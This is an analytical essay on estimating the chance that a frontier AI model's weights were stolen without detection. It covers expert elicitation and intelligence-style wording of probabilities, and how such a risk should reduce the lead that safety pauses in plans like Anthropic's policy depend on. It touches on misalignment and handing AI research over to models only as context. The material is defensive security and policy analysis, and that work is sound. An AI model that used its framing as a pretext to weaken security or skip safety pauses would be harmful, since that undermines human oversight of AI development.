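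The senators also asked whether a company would notify the government if it detected, suspected or reasonably assessed that a foreign-linked actor had accessed or copied its weights. They were right to include suspicions, because a duty to report only confirmed thefts would leave out every intrusion in which the developer never established what was taken.

Suppose all five companies answer Khanna completely and honestly, and all say they have noticed no theft in the past two years. If the same set of inputs applies to all five, the chance of this result is 90% under the low set, 47% under the middle one and 25% under the high one. The estimate for any one company would then fall from 28% to 17%. A company that knows only that it has noticed no theft itself would estimate 26%. Members of the public, who see only that nobody has announced a theft, would estimate 23% if companies announce two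 in five of the thefts they notice. Collecting private answers from several companies is therefore worthwhile, although the five probably differ in their defences and in how much states want their models, so the true benefit would be smaller.

The number of known attempts will be harder to interpret. A company that reports four failed attempts may face more attacks than one that reports none, or it may just be better at detecting them. If the first company thinks it detects half of all attempts, it probably missed about four, and those are more likely to have succeeded than the ones it caught. Google has found that state-backed spies increasingly target AI companies, so a leading developer that reports no attempts should worry Khanna more than one that reports several.

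Neither set of letters includes a direct question about how many thefts the companies would miss. It would help to ask each company what share of test thefts its security staff noticed in the past year and how far back its records of outgoing data go. A company could answer both questions without naming employees or describing particular defences, though it might reasonably want to answer in private.

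### From evidence to an estimate

Whoever makes the estimate should first name the model, the attacker and the date. Each attacker needs a separate figure. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a particular model's weights are secretly held by the strongest rival state at 12%, by another state at 5%, by a criminal group at 3% and by an employee's unauthorised business partner at 4%. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one of them has the weights is 22%. A plan that depends on staying ahead of the rival state should use the 12%, while a plan to prevent terrorism might need the 22%. The same evidence can also affect the figures differently. A criminal group would probably demand a ransom, so a year without a demand should lower the 3% by much more than the 12%.

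Outsiders can't easily name the model in question when the best one is secret. In an August 2026 letter, published in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Banks asked the US Treasury secretary how hard it would be for China to steal the most powerful undisclosed models, meaning those a company has finished training but only its own staff know about. Fewer people and machines usually need access to such a model, which makes theft harder, but it may also be the model a rival wants most. A government that estimates the risk only for released models could miss the one the developer's lead depends on.

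The next step is to ask several experts for the inputs, preferably before they talk to each other. If the most senior person in a meeting says 10%, few colleagues will say 60%. Each expert should give a low, a middle and a high value for the number of serious attempts, the chance of success and the fraction of thefts that are never noticed, with a written reason for each. They can then see each other's answers anonymously, argue about the reasons and revise their figures in private. RAND's experts went through several rounds of this kind when they scored attack methods.

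Asking experts about these inputs is better than asking them directly for the probability of a theft, because few people know enough to judge the whole question. A specialist in foreign intelligence may know how often a state attacks technology companies but not how good the developer's alarms are. Experts should be free to skip an input. The organiser can also include a few questions with known answers, such as how long victims of espionage took to find the intruder in a given year. Experts whose ranges rarely contain the right answer should count for less.

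The organiser then has to combine the results, and the combined figure depends on the method. For the three sets of inputs, the ordinary average is 28%. Another common method is to convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds and take the cube root. This gives 17%, because the 2% pulls the result down more strongly. The ordinary average is right when the sets describe different possible worlds and exactly one of them is true, as in the worked estimate. The choice is less clear when the figures come from experts who each know different things. The organiser should choose the method before seeing the answers.

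The final estimate should come with a range, such as "26%, with a range of 2% to 60%". A developer that has to act today should act on the 26%. That figure already expresses uncertainty, but the range shows how far it could move if the developer learned more, and so whether to spend money on finding out. If every reasonable set of inputs gave between 24% and 28%, more research would not be worth paying for.

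Finally, each estimate needs a date and a list of events that would prompt a revision, such as an intruder on a server near the weights, a poor result in a test theft, a confirmed theft at another developer, or a warning from an intelligence agency. Without such an event, the estimate should still rise slightly each month because the model has been exposed for longer, unless another month without a noticed theft is strong enough evidence to outweigh this. Keeping the old versions lets others see whether the analysts changed the estimate because of evidence or because somebody disliked it.

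### How US intelligence agencies would word it

US intelligence analysts have rules for expressing probabilities in words. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued them in January 2015 and has since amended them. ODNI's *ICD 203*, whose formal title is *Analytic Standards*, gives analysts seven terms to choose from, each with a numerical range:

| Term | Probability | Result from the worked estimate |
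|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1% to 5% | Low set, 2% |
| Very unlikely | 5% to 20% | |
| Unlikely | 20% to 45% | Middle set, 22%; combined estimate, 26% |
| Roughly even chance | 45% to 55% | |
| Likely | 55% to 80% | High set, 60% |
| Very likely | 80% to 95% | |
| Almost certain | 95% to 99% | |

An analyst would therefore call an undetected theft "unlikely". Many readers would take that to mean they could ignore it, although a 26% risk can be too high to ignore. The same word would cover 44%, which would justify a different plan. Small changes can also alter the word. Combining the three sets by their odds gives 17%, which makes the theft "very unlikely".

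The directive requires more than a word, however. Analysts should explain what causes the uncertainty, including gaps in their knowledge, and how far the judgement depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change how uncertain they are. An assessment that follows these rules, and adds the number, might read:

> It is unlikely (about 26%) that an outside actor held a usable copy of Model X on 30 November 2026 without the developer's knowledge. Reasonable assumptions give estimates from 2% to 60%. The range is wide mainly because we do not know how many serious attempts states have made to steal the weights. We also assume that the developer would never notice 30% to 70% of thefts. Reliable intelligence on attempts against the developer, or the results of realistic test thefts, would narrow the range.

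Analysts often add a level of confidence, which describes how good their evidence is. Here it would be low. Under ICD 203, they should not put the confidence level in the same sentence as the probability, since a reader might confuse "low confidence" with a low chance of theft. But the directive doesn't define the levels, so agencies may use "low" and "moderate" for evidence of the same quality. The National Intelligence University (2024) gives the lack of definitions as a reason agencies have struggled to apply the directive. It is safer to list the missing evidence, as the example does.

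*ICs Struggle to Express*, an article on the CIA's website, describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, partly because of dissatisfaction with the intelligence that the White House and other senior officials were getting. A percentage is especially useful for a possible theft of weights because the reader may need to use it in another calculation, which is impossible with the word "unlikely".

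## How far a possible theft should reduce a plan's lead

Some safety plans depend on a lead, the number of months a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival in AI capability. While the lead lasts, the developer can stop building stronger models and work on making its existing ones safe. If a rival secretly has a copy of the developer's best model, the developer may not have that time.

### How long the lead is now

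Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines their scores on many public tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. On average, the open models were four months behind. The gap is six months if an open model has to score strictly higher than a closed model to count as having caught up.

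The same index can also give a gap of about seven months, because open models trailed by eight points on average and, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 gives one reason such figures differ. Developers release models weeks or months apart, so a trailing model seldom exactly matches one of the leaders' earlier models, and the gap depends on whether it is compared with the next model up or the next one down. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each group.

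The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking skills separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, found that the best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

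AISI warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months, based on Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3.

A plan that concerns one country should measure the lead over that country's best models, whether or not their weights are public. China's lag has averaged seven months since 2023, but Epoch AI found gaps as short as four months and as long as 14.

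Six months is a reasonable round figure for the US lead, but all of these measurements compare models that companies have released or let others test. If a spy agency copied the newest Claude model yesterday and kept it secret, every figure above would be the same. Unreleased models can cause the opposite error. If a US developer's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one, its lead is longer than the public tests show, unless its rival also has a better model that it hasn't released.

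### Plans that count on a lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying the development and release of certain models as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. It applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close to developing one. It ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

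A possible theft makes this commitment harder to apply. Read literally, it might not cover theft, because a thief hasn't developed a model, even though the thief would have the same abilities as a developer. If Anthropic counts thefts, it has to decide whether a 26% chance of an undetected theft is compatible with clear evidence that nobody else is close. The policy doesn't address this or define a significant lead in months. Its change log also records that in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats its ASL-3 Security Standard covers, although a state could use such people to end Anthropic's lead.

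Other plans give the lead in months. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes a Plan C in which a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. A later roadmap for Plan C assumes a lead of one to 12 months. According to a summary, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the company would by default pause once its models can take over AI research and safety work. It would use most of its lead to make them trustworthy, then hand them control of further development. It would save some of the lead because the models also need time to proceed safely after the handover.

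### An average that misleads

The effective lead is what remains of the measured lead once we take a possible undetected theft into account. Suppose the measured lead is L months, the probability that the rival holds a stolen copy is p, and the lead would be only R months if it did. The average is then:

(1 − p)L + pR

With L = 6, R = 1 and p = 0.25, the average effective lead is 4.5 + 0.25, or 4.75 months. The 25% is close to the worked estimate of 26% for theft by anyone. With a 12% chance that one particular rival has the copy, the average is 5.4 months.

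The 4.75-month average is easy to misuse because the lead is either six months, if there was no theft, or one month, if there was. Any plan that needs more than one month and at most six has a 75% chance of working. Shortening a five-month plan to four therefore gains nothing in this example, even though only the four-month plan is shorter than the average lead.

The average can still help a government compare how many months of lead two security programmes would preserve. But a developer deciding whether to start a four-month pause needs the probability that the lead will last four months.

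That probability also depends on how uncertain L is. Suppose that without a theft the lead is equally likely to be four, six or eight months, which is roughly the spread of the measurements above. With a 25% chance that a theft has cut it to one month, the chances are:

| Months the plan needs | Chance the lead is long enough, ignoring theft | Chance after allowing for theft |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
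| 5 | 67% | 50% |
| 7 | 33% | 25% |

A developer would give the five-month plan a 75% chance of success if it considered only theft, 67% if it considered only measurement, and 50% if it considered both.

### What a stolen copy is worth to a rival

R depends mainly on the age of the stolen model, the rival's computing power, and whether the rival knows how to train a better one.

A rival that steals a model the leader surpassed three months ago is still about three months behind, even if the theft happened last week. If the leader surpassed the model longer ago than the measured lead, the copy adds little, because the rival's own models are already as good.

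When the leader pauses, the stolen copy stops falling further behind. Let R be the number of months the rival then needs to build something as good as the model at which the leader stopped. If the copy is k months behind that model, and the rival improves the copy at s times the leader's usual speed, this takes k/s months. The rival could also ignore the copy and catch up with its own models in L months, so R is the smaller of k/s and L.

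With a measured lead of six months, the lead that remains is:

| How far the copy trails the leader's best model | Rival improves it at half the leader's speed | At the same speed | At twice the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 1 month | 0.5 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 5 months | 6 months | 5 months | 2.5 months |

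In the third row, stealing the model doesn't help a rival working at half speed match the leader sooner, because its own models would do so by the same time. But the rival can use the stolen model until then, for example for hacking, so a theft can do harm even if it doesn't shorten the lead.

The rival's speed depends partly on its computing power. A few dozen chips may be enough to run a stolen model, but training a successor takes far more. In an essay arguing that democracies must stay ahead in AI, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in developing frontier models. Anthropic has an interest in emphasising chips because it wants the United States to keep its advantage in them. But if Anthropic is right, China's shortage of chips would make a stolen model less useful as a starting point for the next one.

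The rival also needs training methods, and the weights reveal little about these. Banerjee thinks stolen weights would show a model's architecture but give few other research insights. They might give more if the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, since a thief might then get trade secrets by asking the model for them. A commenter on his article doubted that current models were trained on such documents.

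However, Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too. That seems right, because an intruder who can get the weights out should have no trouble copying a few pages of notes, provided they can find the right ones. A developer that discovers a theft of weights should therefore assume that the thief can build on them, unless the thief is short of chips.

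A rival could move at twice the leader's usual speed, as in the table's third column, if the stolen model speeds up AI research itself. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes research five times as fast. A rival that stole a model three months behind the leader's best, and got the whole fivefold benefit, would need only about 18 days to catch up. Few rivals could get the whole benefit, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. But the example shows why stealing an unreleased model could end a lead much faster than stealing one that customers already use.

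Stolen weights are worth less when open models are close behind, as Banerjee points out. If a rival has a stolen copy that is three months old and progresses as fast as the leader, the theft gains it only one month when open models are four months behind the leader, but 11 months when they are 14 months behind.

These differences make a single value of R a simplification. Suppose the 25% probability of theft consists of a 10% chance that the rival has the newest model, a 10% chance that it has a three-month-old copy it can improve at the leader's speed, and a 5% chance that it has a copy it can't improve. If the measured lead is six months, a four-month pause fails with probability 20% and a two-month pause with probability 10%. Shortening the pause does help in this case, because the shorter pause ends before a rival with the older copy can catch up.

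### Theft while the plan is running

So far, p covers only thefts before the plan began, but the weights are still worth stealing during the plan. If thefts happen at a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of at least one in six months is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. Combined with a 25% chance of an earlier theft, the total chance is 1 − 0.75 × 0.905, or 32%.

The table starts from the same 25% in every case and uses the three theft rates from the worked estimate:

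| Length of the plan | 0.02 thefts a year | 0.2 a year | 0.6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 29% | 35% |
| 6 months | 26% | 32% | 44% |
| 12 months | 26% | 39% | 59% |

A new theft reduces the developer's lead whether or not the developer notices it, since the rival has the model either way. But a developer that notices can change its plan. Anthropic's commitment allows for this, because it lapses when the company stops believing it has a significant lead. A theft that Anthropic misses would not trigger the lapse.

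A theft during the plan usually reduces the lead by less than a theft before it. If the leader pauses for six months and a rival that was six months behind steals the paused model five months in, the rival catches up one month early. If thefts were spread evenly over the six months, the leader would lose three months of lead on average. It would lose all six if the rival already had a copy of the same model on the first day. By the fifth month, the developer has also finished most of its safety work.

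A pause may also change the theft rate. A thief can take months to copy a model that isn't changing, whereas during normal development a slow thief might end up with an outdated one. But a paused developer may be able to let fewer people and machines use the model. Dean considers limits on fast internet connections out of data centres the main difficulty in reaching SL3, and a developer that isn't training anything new should find these limits easier to accept. It would make sense to impose them before the pause starts, when they can still protect the whole lead.

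### Does a bigger lead attract more thieves?

A rival that is 12 months behind has more to gain from a theft than one that is four months behind. States reserve their most capable operations for a handful of targets, and a longer lead might make an AI developer one of them.

Suppose the theft rate doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 a year when the lead doubles from six months to 12. With the worked estimate's middle set of inputs, the chance of an undetected theft then rises from 22% to 39%. If a theft cuts the lead to one month, the average effective lead grows from 4.9 months to 7.7, compared with 9.6 if the longer lead attracted no extra attempts. A plan that needs eight months becomes possible, but the chance of success for a plan that needs only four falls from 78% to 61%.

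Nobody has measured whether theft attempts increase with the size of the lead. Google reported that spies and criminals increasingly targeted AI models and research in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter began with the release of GPT-5.5 and the announcement of Mythos Preview, which AISI counts among the largest jumps in hacking skill it has seen. The timing would fit big advances attracting thieves, but it also fits other explanations, such as hackers having better tools or Google looking harder.

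There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect. A rival can respond only to the lead it knows about, and it may not know how good a developer's unreleased models are. A state may already be trying as hard as it can with the teams it has. And a developer that is far ahead can more easily accept the delays that better security causes. Someone planning around a long lead should at least not assume that the theft rate will be the same as when the lead was short.

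### When to spend the lead

Suppose that spending the lead on safety work gains B if the lead is real and loses C if it isn't. The average result is (1 − p)B − pC. This is positive only if:

p < B / (B + C)

If a wasted pause does three times as much harm as a successful one does good, the developer should pause only when p is below 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

| Loss C compared with gain B | Pause only if p is below |
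|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as large | 33% |
| Three times as large | 25% |
| Five times as large | 17% |
| Nine times as large | 10% |

In this rule, p should be the chance that the lead turns out too short for the plan. That excludes thefts of copies too old to matter, but includes thefts during the plan and the chance that someone measured the lead wrongly. The estimate should also refer to the right rival. If C is three times B, a pause would fail the rule with p set to the 26% chance that anyone holds the model, but pass with p set to a 12% chance that the leading rival state does.

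When the probability of theft is close to the limit, the developer does about equally well whether or not it pauses. At 26%, pausing loses an average of only 0.04B (0.74B − 0.78B). At 12%, it gains an average of 0.52B, and at 60% it loses 1.4B. The range in the worked estimate, from 2% to 60%, therefore includes probabilities at which pausing helps and others at which it hurts.

People can easily overestimate C by including all the harm from a theft. Much of that harm will happen whether or not the developer pauses, so C should include only the extra harm from pausing, such as letting a rival that has stolen the model get ahead. If a developer loses 100 units by pausing after a theft and 80 by carrying on, C should be 20. If a successful pause gains 20, the limit is then 50%. Setting C at 100 would lower the limit to 17% and could rule out a pause that is worth making.

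A developer can also use only part of its lead. In the earlier example with copies of different ages, a four-month pause had a 20% chance of failing and a two-month pause had a 10% chance. Suppose the longer pause gains 1 if it works and loses 3 if it fails, while the shorter one gains 0.6 and loses 1.5. The average result is 0.20 for four months and 0.39 for two. With no risk of theft, the four-month pause would have been better. A developer in this position should do its most valuable safety work first and decide after two months whether to continue.

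### Does discounting the lead encourage racing?

A possible theft can become an excuse to skip safety work. An executive could argue that because a rival may already have the model, the company has no time to pause and should build the next one as fast as possible. Rivals that hear this may speed up too. Executives can make this argument without any evidence of a theft, since nobody can rule one out, and it suits companies that already want to keep going. The roadmap for Plan C assumes that even a responsible leader will be biased towards proceeding, and it predicts that companies will in practice make their models more capable too quickly.

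Anthropic already makes a version of this argument in its policy, without mentioning theft. It warns that if one developer pauses while others with weak protections continue, those others will set the pace and the world could end up less safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic fears less responsible developers would take the lead. If a possible theft shortens the lead Anthropic believes it has, this reason to keep developing applies sooner.

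But ignoring the possibility of theft would not lengthen the lead. A developer that uses four months of a lead it doesn't have gets the same bad result whether or not it estimated the risk of theft. A high probability of theft also doesn't always favour speed, because a spy may still be able to reach the developer's servers. If the developer rushes to build a model three months more advanced and the spy takes that one too, the gap between the two countries stays the same and both have a more dangerous model.

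*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* goes further, arguing that US developers would lose almost nothing by slowing down early if they coordinate with one another, their security is bad, and China advances mostly by using leaked US models and methods. They could go as fast as China would without the leaks. In the break-even rule, C is then close to zero, so even a high probability of theft would not be a reason to skip the pause.

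The strength of this reply depends on how fast the rival can advance by itself. During a six-month pause, a rival that depends entirely on leaks gains nothing, one that can advance at half the leader's usual speed gains three months, and one that can match that speed gains all six. The public evidence doesn't suggest that Chinese companies depend entirely on leaks. Distillation of US models clearly helps them, but people who train models disagree about how much. So a pause would probably shrink the US lead, though by less than it would if Chinese progress didn't depend on US models at all.

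The condition that US developers coordinate also matters, because if the leader slows down while another keeps going, a thief can steal from the one that kept going. The leader's slowdown then does little to delay China, and it lets the other US developer catch up.

A likely theft is often a better reason to improve security than to move faster. Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's SL4 by the time models can automate AI research, though Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations alone. For a developer planning a six-month pause, cutting the theft rate from 0.6 a year to 0.02 would lower the chance of a theft during the pause from 26% to 1%. A thief who already had a copy would keep it, but would be unlikely to get a newer one during the pause.

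Governments can also seek time for safety work that doesn't depend on keeping the model secret. In Greenblatt's Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for this work, while his Plan A relies on strong international cooperation to provide about ten. If both countries agreed to slow down, a stolen model would give its holder less of an advantage, provided inspectors could check that nobody was secretly using it to train a successor. Such an agreement would be much harder to reach than a company's decision to pause. But the more likely it is that the lead is already gone, the less a government gives up by offering a joint slowdown.

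A developer could set B, C and the resulting limit before anyone calculates p, and show them to an outside reviewer, so that the estimate doesn't become an excuse. An executive who then wants to cancel a pause because of a possible theft would have to show which input changed, and should also have to explain why the next model would be harder to steal.
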